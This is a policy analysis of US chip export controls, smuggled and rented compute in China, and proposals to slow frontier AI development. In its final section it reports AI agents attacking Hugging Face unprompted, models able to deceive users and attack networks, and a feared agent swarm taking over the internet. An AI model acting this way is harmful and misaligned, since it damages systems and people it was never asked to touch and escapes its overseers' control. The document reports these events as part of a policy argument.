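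The best evidence against a severe chip shortage is that Beijing left 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. It probably would not have done so if it thought its developers were losing a decisive race for lack of chips. But it may care more about Huawei and be willing to accept weaker models for a few years in order to have its own chip industry later.

### Whether imports would hold Huawei back

Nvidia's main argument is that keeping American chips out of China gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow, improve its chips and eventually set global standards. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the controls.

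Huawei is far behind Nvidia. Anthropic cites an analysis of both companies' plans in which Huawei's chips provide 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Even with that falling share, Huawei's output would grow by half if Nvidia's tripled over the same period. The comparison omits other Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon, and the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves. It measures only arithmetic speed, but running a large model also depends on fast memory, which Anthropic says China can't make at scale.

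China accounted for about 2% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. If a dollar spent on Hopper chips buys about as much compute as a dollar spent on Nvidia's other products, the 2026 sales added roughly half as much compute as Huawei was making. Because Huawei isn't China's only source of chips, continued sales at that pace would raise Chinese compute by less than 50%, which would shorten the lag by less than two or three months.

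This assumes that Huawei would make the same number of chips either way, which depends on what limits its output. If Huawei can't find enough buyers, each imported H200 replaces one of its chips and slows its growth. If it can already sell everything it makes, imports add to China's total supply of chips and Huawei loses little. The developers' complaints suggest that it can sell everything, since customers desperate for chips would presumably buy any reasonable substitute. Chip factories also need equipment that China can't make or freely buy, however many orders Huawei gets.

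Nvidia's argument is stronger over a longer period. Without Nvidia's sales, Huawei's higher profits would pay for research, and developers who have to use its chips will write software that makes them easier to use. An invented example shows how strong this effect would need to be to increase China's chip supply. Suppose that with sales, Huawei's output grows by 50% a year and imports always match it, so China gets twice what Huawei makes. Without sales, Huawei's output doubles every year. China's yearly supply would then be smaller without sales for about two years and five months, and larger after that. If Huawei's output grows by only 65% a year without sales, China's yearly supply would take more than seven years to catch up.

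Beijing restricted H200 imports to encourage companies to use Chinese processors, so it seems to believe that imports would greatly reduce demand for Chinese chips. That gives some support to Nvidia's view that selling chips to China weakens Huawei. But the restrictions already protect Huawei's market, whatever Washington decides, so permitting sales would weaken Huawei less than Nvidia suggests.

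The Match Act would restrict the equipment that Huawei's suppliers need. That would limit how much Huawei could gain from extra customers, making it less risky to refuse to sell chips to China. But Congress has softened the act, which would now let foreign companies service restricted machines in China if they get American permission. An earlier version would have banned this.

### Anthropic's case and Nvidia's

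| | Anthropic | Nvidia and other supporters of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the controls so far | they have held China back, and loopholes explain why it is still close | they leak, and tighter ones may not hold |
| Huawei | little sign that it can challenge American chips | a protected market will help it grow |
| What to do | tighten controls on chips and equipment, and stop distillation | sell China older chips and use the income for research |
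| Commercial interest | sells models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, and needs a great many chips itself | sells the chips |

Anthropic thinks that closing the loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It cites a study in which tighter controls leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The formula above gives a lead of 11 months for an 11-fold advantage if methods spread at once, and 18 months if they spread only as fast as models. The lower half of Anthropic's range is plausible if American developers can keep their methods secret. A 24-month lead would require a 25-fold advantage if methods spread only as fast as models, and a 225-fold advantage if they spread at once.

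A weakness in Anthropic's argument is that it can explain almost any result. Anthropic can credit the controls for a wide gap and blame smuggling and distillation for a narrow one. The events of November provide a better test. Nvidia has stopped its licensed sales and the government has restricted overseas computing, so the gap on private tests should widen during 2027 if a lack of compute is holding China back. A gap that stayed at six to eight months would count against Anthropic's argument, unless large numbers of chips were still reaching Chinese developers.

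Nvidia's argument that Chinese revenue pays for American research is its weakest, because that revenue is only 2% of its sales. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said demand for its newest chips was so strong that the November rule wouldn't reduce revenue at all. If Nvidia can sell everything it makes, it loses little by not selling to China. Hopper chips such as the H200 also come from the same type of production line as Blackwell chips, so an H200 for a Chinese customer might mean one fewer Blackwell for an American one.

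### Whether a compute lead loses its value

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that having more compute than everyone else will soon stop mattering much. They start from a standard equation for how well a language model predicts text:

L = 1070 C^(−0.155) + 1.7

L is the model's loss, or average prediction error, and C is its effective training compute. L cannot fall below 1.7 with any amount of compute, and each tenfold increase in C removes only about 30% of the error above 1.7.

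They then compare a developer whose budget stays at $1,000 with a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year, while hardware and methods improve for both. The leader's advantage peaks after about three years and then shrinks, because its additional spending removes less and less error. The timing of the peak is very sensitive to the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the peak comes after about ten years.

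Unlike a developer with $1,000, China is also increasing its spending. If it always has a tenth of the leader's compute, the gap in loss shrinks from the start. With 10²⁶ FLOP the leader's loss is 1.80, and with 10²⁵ the follower's is 1.84. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year for both, this gap shrinks by about a third every year, but the follower stays ten months behind. Both measures describe the same situation, so the argument depends on whether small differences in loss matter.

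Small differences between models can matter a great deal on long tasks. Suppose the leader's model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and the follower's 98%. On a task with 100 steps that must all succeed, the leader's model finishes 37% of the time and the follower's 13%. If their error rates later fall to 0.1% and 0.2%, the two models do about equally well on short tasks, but the leader keeps a similar advantage on a task of 1,000 steps, finishing 37% of the time against about 14%. Gundlach and colleagues likewise find that the advantage lasts longer when a task has more steps.

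Their own evidence is mixed. Among models sold at a similar low price, the best have been getting closer to the best models overall. Among models with a similar number of parameters, the gap seems constant or growing, though they call the parameter data inconclusive. They are also unsure whether the argument applies to reinforcement learning, which can take a model beyond what people have written.

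The record for China doesn't settle the question either. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 was about nine points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025, and Kimi K3 was about four and a half points behind Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Both comparisons have a margin of error of several points, so the gap may not have narrowed, and scaling01's trend lines for the United States and China don't converge.

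If Gundlach and colleagues are right, China will soon have AI that can do tasks of fixed difficulty, such as recognising faces in a crowd or censoring posts, whatever the United States does about chips. That supports selling chips where the concern is such tasks, but not where it is a contest, such as one side's hackers against the other's defenders, in which being slightly better at long tasks may decide who wins.

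### What the extra months are for

Supporters of chip controls often say that the United States needs a longer lead before it can regulate or slow its own developers. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* recounts how Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how long that lead would have to be. None had a clear answer. Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent excuse, because Americans keep feeling that China is about to overtake them, regardless of test results.

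The effect of losing three months of America's lead is hard to estimate without knowing what the lead is for, but it can be estimated for some uses. Suppose defenders get a new American model immediately and repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every four months. If China has an equivalent model after eight months, 25% of the systems that were vulnerable at the start are still exposed, compared with 42% if it has one after five months.

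Other uses of a lead require a minimum amount of time. If a new safety test takes a year to develop, an eight-month lead is too short even without chip sales, so the sales make no difference. A lead also does little for safety if American developers spend it racing one another. Giving defenders early access to Mythos Preview was one way to use a lead. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

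### Findings that would favour selling or refusing

Refusing to sell China advanced chips costs the United States some sales. At the autumn 2026 pace, China would buy about $9.6 billion of Hopper chips a year. If those purchases shortened China's lag by two or three months, refusing would give up $3–5 billion of yearly revenue for each month of lead. The lost revenue per month of lead would be higher if the chips shortened the lag by less, and close to zero if Nvidia could sell the same production to someone else. China has also promised countermeasures against the November rule, which could cost more than the lost sales.

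On the evidence so far, imported chips would mostly add to Huawei's output rather than replace it for the next two or three years, and refusing to sell them would cost American companies little. This favours refusing for anyone who could use a few extra months, though several findings could change that.

| Question | Finding that would favour selling | Finding that would favour refusing |
|---|---|---|
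| Is Huawei short of buyers or of production? | it has unsold chips, or cut its expansion plans when H200s arrived | customers are waiting months for its chips |
| How fast would Huawei grow without imports? | its output doubles every year despite limits on equipment | its output grows by half or less |
| Does less compute widen the gap? | the gap on private tests stays the same through 2027, though few foreign chips get in | the gap grows by several months |
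| Does distillation replace chips? | developers with few chips keep up by copying outputs | copying helps mainly those with plenty of chips |
| Would anyone use the lead? | developers release models just as fast however far ahead they are | defenders or regulators have a plan that needs the extra months |

Huawei's order book would be especially good evidence of whether imported chips replace Chinese ones. American officials could learn something about it from the delivery times Huawei quotes to customers outside China. They could also look at the companies that each received about 10,000 H200s and compare their orders from Huawei before and after the chips arrived. If those orders didn't fall, the H200s added to Chinese compute, and the case for selling would depend on what Huawei might do several years from now.

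## How much restricted computing power reaches Chinese developers anyway

Refusing to sell China advanced chips slows its developers only if they can't get the same computing power another way. Their two main alternatives are smuggled chips, which Nvidia sold legally in other countries, and rented time on chips in data centres outside China. The United States government must decide how much effort to put into tracking chips, requiring licences for exports to third countries and regulating rental. That depends on how much computing power Chinese developers get by each route and how much of it each measure would stop.

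### Four sources of computing power

Researchers compare chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would do as many operations per second. A B200, a Blackwell chip, counts as about 2.5. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, tries to count all the computing power available to Chinese companies.

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Share of total |
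|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

A colleague who worked backwards from the needs of China's AI models also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. But these figures measure only arithmetic speed, and ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always perform as advertised. Smuggled and rented Nvidia chips may therefore make up a larger share of the computing power developers can use.

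### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher figure for smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). By Epoch AI's count, this is roughly a third of China's total, twice the share in the table. But Epoch AI's total includes only chips inside China, while ChinaTalk's also includes rentals. Leaving out rentals raises ChinaTalk's share from 16% to 25%, so much of the apparent disagreement comes from what each total includes.

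Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted from the legal supply chain. Half of that comes from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI discounted the total because many allegations are unproven, then scaled it up, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all diversion. The result was 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by what each one sells, and gives 700,000.

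The detection rate is close to a guess. Epoch AI based it partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and thinks it could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The dealer figures are also uncertain. They build on a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), which estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. CNAS inferred part of this from 132 online listings, using inventory figures it called patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk also used the CNAS estimate, so the three estimates agree partly because they share assumptions.

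Customs records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those servers may not have contained restricted chips, which would make this estimate too high, but it also leaves out shipments through countries other than Malaysia.

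### Megaspeed and the December testimony

The largest unresolved case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, represent 111,000 H100-equivalents, or 39% of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's database. US authorities are investigating, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The missing chips could be in China, but they could also be in a warehouse or at a site Nvidia didn't inspect.

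Testimony in December by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, did little to settle this. The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang vows to ‘get to the bottom’ of chip diversion* reports that he told Congress Megaspeed had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge", and that he promised to keep investigating. In his opening statement at the Senate hearing on 3 December, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited "troubling reports" of diversion as grounds for concern, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), but his citing them doesn't make them stronger evidence.

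Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had privately acknowledged that China received some diverted chips. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026) notes that the diverted chips weren't necessarily Nvidia's. Meeks also said that Nvidia's general counsel knew of no checks on H200s after they were shipped to China. If Nvidia doesn't check where its chips are, its executives' belief that nobody diverted them is weak evidence.

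### Counting rented chips

Rental is even harder to count, because cloud companies don't reveal how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk combined estimates for known projects with an allowance for undiscovered ones. Three of the best-documented deals are ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia (The Online Citizen, *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia*, 2026), Tencent's 15,000 from a Japanese provider, and some 2,300 Blackwells that the start-up INF Tech uses in Indonesia. Together they equal about 133,000 H100s, only 13% of ChinaTalk's central estimate.

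*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that China rents between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The top figure is roughly everything that cloud companies had available to rent, and King thinks the true number is probably near the bottom of the range. With ChinaTalk's figures for the other sources, 670,000 would be 27% of China's total computing power. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, projects that the rented share will be a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

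*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in South East Asia. ChinaTalk suspects that distance from China makes rented chips unsuitable for large training runs, but this seems doubtful, because during training the chips mainly exchange data with one another inside the data centre.

Tan also says INF Tech has far too few chips to train a new frontier model. But if its chips were busy 40% of the time, they could do 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in under four weeks, which is probably how much Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took to train. A developer would need more chips for experiments and failed runs, but even a rental of this size could matter.

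### The November rule and the two bills

One part of the Commerce Department's rule, which took effect on 19 November, covers rented computing power. Anyone sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know the centre gives companies based in China, or with a parent company there, access to more than a set amount of computing power. Linked data centres count as one towards this limit. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the limit at about 758 H100s or 334 B200s.

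A data centre just under the limit could still train Kimi K2 Thinking in a little over five months, on the same assumption about how busy the chips are. The limit would be a greater obstacle to a company that wanted to train a much larger model or serve millions of users.

Another part requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. It exempts recipients with American headquarters if they file reports.

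| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Main target | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule on data centres | in force | rental outside the United States | American data centres and small rentals |
| Commerce licences for five countries | in force | smuggling through those countries | other routes |
| Remote Access Security Act | passed by the House, not law | rental, including in the United States | everything until Commerce writes rules under it |
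| Chip Security Act | not law | smuggling | rental and chips already in China |
| Nvidia's tracking requirement | announced | smuggling by some foreign cloud providers | other buyers and rental |

The Remote Access Security Act would matter even with the rule in force, because it would remove an obvious argument for a company challenging the rule in court, that Commerce lacked the authority to issue it. Commerce had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, and it had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as an apparent expansion of the department's authority.

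The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable and would make chipmakers tell the government if they suspected that any had reached prohibited users. The Standard reports that Nvidia announced at the end of November that it would require certain foreign cloud providers to use its own tracking technology. This could achieve part of the bill's aim, but Nvidia, which profits from every sale, would be deciding which customers to track.

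### How a chip can prove where it is

One way to verify a chip's location is to time its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes t milliseconds, then

distance from the server ≤ 100t kilometres

A chip that responds to a server in the Malaysian state of Johor within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres from that server. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Johor, because a response from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

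A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be in China, or the network may be busy or the cable indirect. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply helps with busy networks but not with indirect cables. The method also can't reliably tell Hong Kong from Shenzhen because they are too close together. If someone extracts a chip's secret key, a computer in Malaysia can reply in its place. An unplugged chip doesn't reply at all, so an inspector would have to find out whether it is broken, in storage or gone.

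The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how common smuggling is. Suppose the test flags 90% of smuggled chips and 1% of honestly used ones (both rates are invented for illustration). If 2% of a million tracked chips have been smuggled, the test flags 18,000 smuggled chips and 9,800 honestly used ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If only 0.2% have been smuggled, 85% of the alarms are false. That would be tolerable if each alarm led to a visit to a data centre, but not if each alarm automatically switched off the chip.

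However accurate the test is, it can't detect rental, because a rented chip is exactly where its owner said it would be.

### Which measure removes more

The estimates allow a rough comparison. For either route,

capacity removed = capacity at stake × share stopped × (1 − share replaced)

Chips already smuggled into China will stay there, so better enforcement can reduce only new smuggling, which Epoch AI puts at 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. The rental rule also applies to chips already installed abroad. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that data centres serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. The rule could therefore affect all of ChinaTalk's 1,026,000, except rentals in the United States or below the limit.

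The shares stopped in this table are invented, and it assumes that nobody replaces what they lose.

| Share stopped | Removed by a year of action against smuggling | Removed by the rental rule |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 120,000 | 257,000 |
| 50% | 240,000 | 513,000 |
| 75% | 360,000 | 770,000 |

The rental rule would remove about twice as much computing power as equally effective enforcement against smuggling. Stopping half of all rentals would cut China's total by 18%, which would add 0.9 to 1.5 months to its lag by the formula used for chip sales. Stopping half of a year's smuggling would add 0.4 to 0.7 months.

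Acting against smuggling would remove more computing power than the rental rule if Chinese companies could easily replace what they rent. They could move their work to data centres in the United States, which the rule doesn't cover. If each measure stops half of what it targets and smugglers replace none of their loss, the rental rule removes less once renters replace more than 53% of theirs. Extending the rule to US data centres would therefore help protect its effect.

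The estimates are also uncertain enough that the order could reverse. If smuggling in 2025 was near the top of Epoch AI's range, at about 1.3 million, and rentals were at the bottom of ChinaTalk's, at 600,000, smuggling would be about twice as large as rentals and the better target.

### Why leaks don't prove that controls fail

Supporters and opponents of chip controls both cite smuggling, but the number of smuggled chips alone doesn't prove either side right. Judging the controls requires comparing the computing power China has with what it would have had without them.

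By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies had access to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents of foreign chips, whether bought, smuggled or rented. How much the controls reduced that supply depends on how much the companies would have acquired without them. To use two invented totals, if they would have acquired 4 million, the controls cut their foreign supply by about half despite the leaks, but if they would have acquired 2 million, the controls had almost no effect. A new smuggling case doesn't help us judge which total is closer to the truth.

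Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the same budget buys only half to two-thirds as many. Nvidia won't service them, although engineers elsewhere may be able to. King expects China to own less than 5% as much computing power as the United States in 2026, and takes this as a sign that the controls on sales are working.

But smuggled and rented chips still matter. Without them, China would have had 52% less computing power and, by the same formula, its developers would have been another three to five and a half months behind. That is an upper limit on what perfect enforcement could have achieved, because companies would have replaced some of the lost computing power.

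### Costs to lawful buyers and allies

The rule makes a chip seller find out who its customer's customers are and who owns them. If a data centre won't say, the seller must presume that it serves restricted companies unless other evidence resolves the doubt. Large cloud companies can afford these checks more easily than small ones. A Malaysian data centre company also needs a licence for chips that a nearby American competitor can import by filing reports. Malaysia's government may reasonably resent this, since it introduced its own permits in July 2025 to stop chips from leaving the country.

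The rule also burdens some countries that have little to do with the rental trade. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that chip designers in Israel face immediate disruption unless they already have American approval, because the rule covers the factories that make and package their chips.

Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of South East Asia's planned capacity under contracts of five to seven years. If those contracts collapse, data centre owners may turn to Chinese chips instead. China has few chips to spare for export, so the danger is small for now, but it could grow before the contracts would have ended. China has also promised countermeasures, which could be damaging. It restricted rare earth exports after the United States widened its controls in 2025, and it makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American defence companies need.

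Rental has an advantage for the United States over smuggling, because American agencies can legally collect information from American cloud providers about their foreign customers. Tan thinks this could reveal what Chinese developers are doing, though nobody has shown publicly how much it does. This is a reason to treat American data centres differently from foreign ones, perhaps by trying a requirement to report large Chinese customers before a ban on serving them.

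The rule will produce better evidence, because foreign data centres above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get licences for their existing Chinese customers. Their applications will let Commerce directly count at least part of the rental market. If they cover close to a million H100-equivalents, rental deserves most of the enforcement effort. A much smaller total would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the estimates were too high or that data centres had not applied.

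## Whether slowing frontier development would buy safety

Chip controls slow developers in other countries. The United States and its leading AI companies must also decide whether to slow themselves, which they can do in three ways. One company can pause its own work, several can slow down together by agreement or because the law requires it, or governments can agree on an international limit and check that everyone keeps to it.

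Whether slowing frontier development would make AI safer depends on four open questions: whether AI is speeding up its own development, whether competitors would also slow down, whether developers would use the extra time to do better safety work, and whether anyone could verify compliance.

### The 2026 proposals and pauses

In July 2026, more than a thousand people at AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked for a way to control the pace of development (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to help build its own successors, which had made progress much faster since about the summer. The second is that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone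 asking them to. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

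President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But at the end of September, he and six companies signed a voluntary accord that included outside auditing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September.

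OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month. Anthropic later moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

| Form of slowdown | Nearest example | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One company's pause | Anthropic's delay | continues until at least January |
| One company's pause | OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI wants common standards, citing what the pause cost it |
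| Coordinated slowdown | proposals by OpenAI and Amodei on 30 November | no agreement or law |
| Verified international limit | an incident hotline between the United States and China | no limit on training |

Both companies kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, Actualno reports. It has since paused further general releases until it gets better at spotting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A law may have a better chance when Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump could veto it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

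### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

A better model can help researchers find more efficient training methods, which then produce a better model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when this loop would keep accelerating even if developers stopped adding staff and computing power. Each improvement has to raise research output enough to bring the next one at least as fast. Their condition is

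r × a × c > 1

The return to research, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort had both been roughly tripling each year, so r is about 1. The gain in capability from better methods, c, is about 6.5, meaning a model gains 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index when methods become 2.7 times as efficient. The last quantity, a, is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that is one point better. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's researchers about 15% more productive.

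Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure is at most about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point over 16 points (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). To reach the threshold, Claude would have had to make them roughly ten times as productive. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because a survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2% to 4% per point.

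Feedback below the threshold can still matter a great deal. At 9% per point, the product r × a × c is about 0.56. By the same equations, algorithmic efficiency then grows in the long run at least 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as it would if AI gave no help with research. With a twofold gain in productivity, the product is 0.28 and the multiplier is about 1.4. A government could reasonably want to slow development in either case, even without self-sustaining acceleration.

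The estimate is also uncertain. In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Nobody has measured *a* directly, and it is probably rising. In April, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. In its R&D Automation Index, published in September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The company has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

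OpenAI has said the share of its research computing spent running coding models grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that AI has become much more useful to its researchers. But if total research effort is now growing much faster than methods improve, r is below 1 and the threshold for a is higher than 15%.

There is also some evidence that agents run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In that contest, 82 improvements had already produced a 33-fold speed-up. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions when they started from a highly optimised version.

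An AI company could settle much of this by randomly assigning research teams either its newest model or the previous one. If the newer model raised the teams' output by 15% for each point of capability, the case for slowing down would be much stronger.

### Whether competitors would slow too

A pause by the leading company delays the frontier by the length of the pause or the company's lead over its nearest rival, whichever is shorter. For example, a six-week pause by a company with a two-week lead delays the frontier by two weeks, and a pause by a company that isn't leading doesn't delay it at all. A pause may still make the company's own models safer.

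Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as calling Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months. By those figures, even a slowdown by every American developer would delay the frontier by at most a year before a Chinese developer caught up. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Two years would require either a Chinese slowdown or the much longer lead that he thinks tighter chip controls would produce.

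This may be too pessimistic, because catching up is easier than leading. Chinese developers would have less to copy if American ones stopped advancing, and might take much longer to pass the frontier than to reach it. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks Amodei understates the American lead in this respect.

American developers haven't all slowed either. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from models OpenAI was still testing.

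OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes shared thresholds that no developer would cross without showing that its safeguards were adequate. The first would depend on whether the developer could still monitor what its model was doing. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and plans to publish its own progress on that measure. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman calls the limits "a high-level idea". Reinforcement learning and extra inference compute can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could make considerable progress without reaching the next threshold.

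Amodei proposes a waiting period instead. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to improve the next generation's capabilities. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. In Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

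The comparison is apt because the same wait has a much larger effect if development speeds up. The table shows the most that the wait could add to the time between generations. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

| Time between generations | 14-day wait adds | 60-day wait adds | 90-day wait adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4% | 16% | 25% |
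| 6 months | 8% | 33% | 49% |
| 1 month | 47% | 200% | 300% |

A legislator who doubts that AI research is accelerating gives up fairly little by accepting the 14-day version. The 90-day version is a substantial restriction even at today's pace of research, so it needs stronger evidence to justify it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that either version would give officials a kill switch over AI and that established companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules.

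### What developers would do with the time

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive their users and attack computer networks, so researchers now have such behaviour to study. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he would use a slowdown for, including more careful operations, longer testing, and interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model.

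Anthropic has used its delay to better protect its model weights and to revise the data and environments it uses to train its models. It now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. Mynavi News reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. OpenAI says it used its September pause for safety and security work.

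These mostly measure effort. Finding 18,000 problems is useful if Anthropic fixes them, but the number doesn't show how much less often the next model will misbehave.

Staff transfers may matter more than the delay. As an invented example, if dangerous models are 24 months away and 100 people at a company work on preventing the danger, they can do 2,400 person-months of safety work in that time.

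| Change | Extra person-months of safety work | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| six-week delay | 150 | 6% |
| 12-month delay | 1,200 | 50% |
| moving another 100 people to safety for 24 months | 2,400 | 100% |

A company can move staff from capability research to safety work without its competitors' agreement, which also slows its capability research. But the new staff take time to become useful, and some tasks have to be done in order. For example, Anthropic needs to secure its systems before it trains the new model, because the theft of its weights can't be undone. A delay helps most with tasks like this, which have to be finished before other work can start.

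Delay can also slow safety research if the newest model is the best tool for doing it. If AI helps safety teams as much as it helps capability teams, not training the next model slows both. Amodei's waiting period avoids some of this loss, because safety teams can use the new model while capability teams wait.

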